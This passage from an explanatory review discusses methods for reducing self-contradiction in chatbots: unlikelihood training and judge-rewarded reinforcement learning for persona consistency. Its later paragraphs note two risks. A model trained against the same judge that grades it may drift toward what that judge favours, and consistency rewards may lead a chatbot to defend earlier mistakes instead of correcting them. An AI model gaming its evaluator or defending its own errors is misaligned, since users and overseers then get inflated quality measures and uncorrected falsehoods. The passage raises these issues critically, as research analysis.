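In one example, a speaker enjoys watching sports but dislikes running. The ordinary chatbot gave "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, so the contradiction was slightly more probable. After unlikelihood training, the figures were 226.9 and 9.4. The training reduced the chatbot's general ability to predict conversation only slightly, as the last row of the table shows.

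The 18% does not mean that the ordinary chatbot would contradict itself 82% of the time. Contradictory sentences in Dialogue NLI share many words with the earlier sentence, while neutral ones may be about something else entirely. Li and colleagues think this overlap made the contradictory sentences probable. The test sentences also came from the same dataset as the training sentences. After a full conversation, the contradictory sentence was still more probable than the neutral one in about 30% of comparisons.

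Li and colleagues did not measure how often their trained chatbot contradicted itself, as Nie and colleagues later pointed out. Even if training makes one contradictory sentence unlikely, the reply the chatbot writes instead may still be contradictory. In Li and colleagues' human evaluations, people preferred chatbots trained with similar losses, designed to reduce either repetition or the overuse of common words, to chatbots trained the ordinary way. Those results support the method in general, but they don't show that it reduces contradictions.

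### Rewarding consistency

Unlikelihood training needs labelled contradictions. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own replies, an automatic judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* to train language models to play human users, such as a patient talking to a therapist, a student with a teacher, or a partner in open-ended conversation. Without this training, simulated patients with depression often seemed cured after a few turns.

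A large Llama model acted as the judge, and Abdulhai and colleagues defined three scores:

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of the speaker's lines that fit the persona it received at the start.
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines that fit everything the speaker wrote earlier.
- **Question-and-answer consistency** measures whether questions about the persona, such as whether the speaker enjoys crowds, would get the same answers from the conversation as from the original description.

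The second score is the closest to detecting self-contradiction. If *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ are the speaker's lines so far, and *J* is 1 when the judge considers two lines consistent and 0 otherwise, the newest line scores

min { *J*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ₜ) : *i* < *t* }.

One conflict is enough to reduce this to 0, much as one is enough for the utterance-based DECODE detector to flag a reply.

Abdulhai and colleagues used the first score as the reward, partly because line-to-line scores were mostly high already. In open-ended conversation, the judge rated 99.2% of the untrained Llama model's lines as consistent with its earlier ones, but only 61.9% as consistent with its persona. The training therefore mainly taught the model to stay in character. A line about having two brothers could earn the full reward if the persona didn't mention siblings, even if the speaker had earlier claimed to be an only child.

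After training, prompt-to-line consistency was higher in relative terms by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. If the open-ended score started at the 61.9% reported above, it rose to about 98%. The trained model also outperformed versions that learned from a fixed set of examples.

The same judge supplied the reward and measured the improvement, which is also the problem with re-ranking. It may be worse here, because training can gradually shift everything the model writes towards what the judge scores highly, while re-ranking only chooses among 40 replies. On prompt-to-line consistency in open-ended conversation, the judge agreed with people's ratings about 75% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another. But that agreement was measured on conversations from before the training, so it may not hold afterwards. DECODE's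 detector also matched human counts well until it was used to choose the replies.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had people assess ten conversations by the trained models, and report that the assessments support the improvement. This is some confirmation, but ten conversations are too few to show how much of the 58.5% gain people would notice, or whether the models contradict themselves less often.

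Rewarding consistency can also discourage justified changes. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise a speaker who has a good reason to change their mind. A simulated patient who felt a little better after a helpful session could lose reward for it, and a chatbot trained this way might defend an earlier mistake instead of correcting it.
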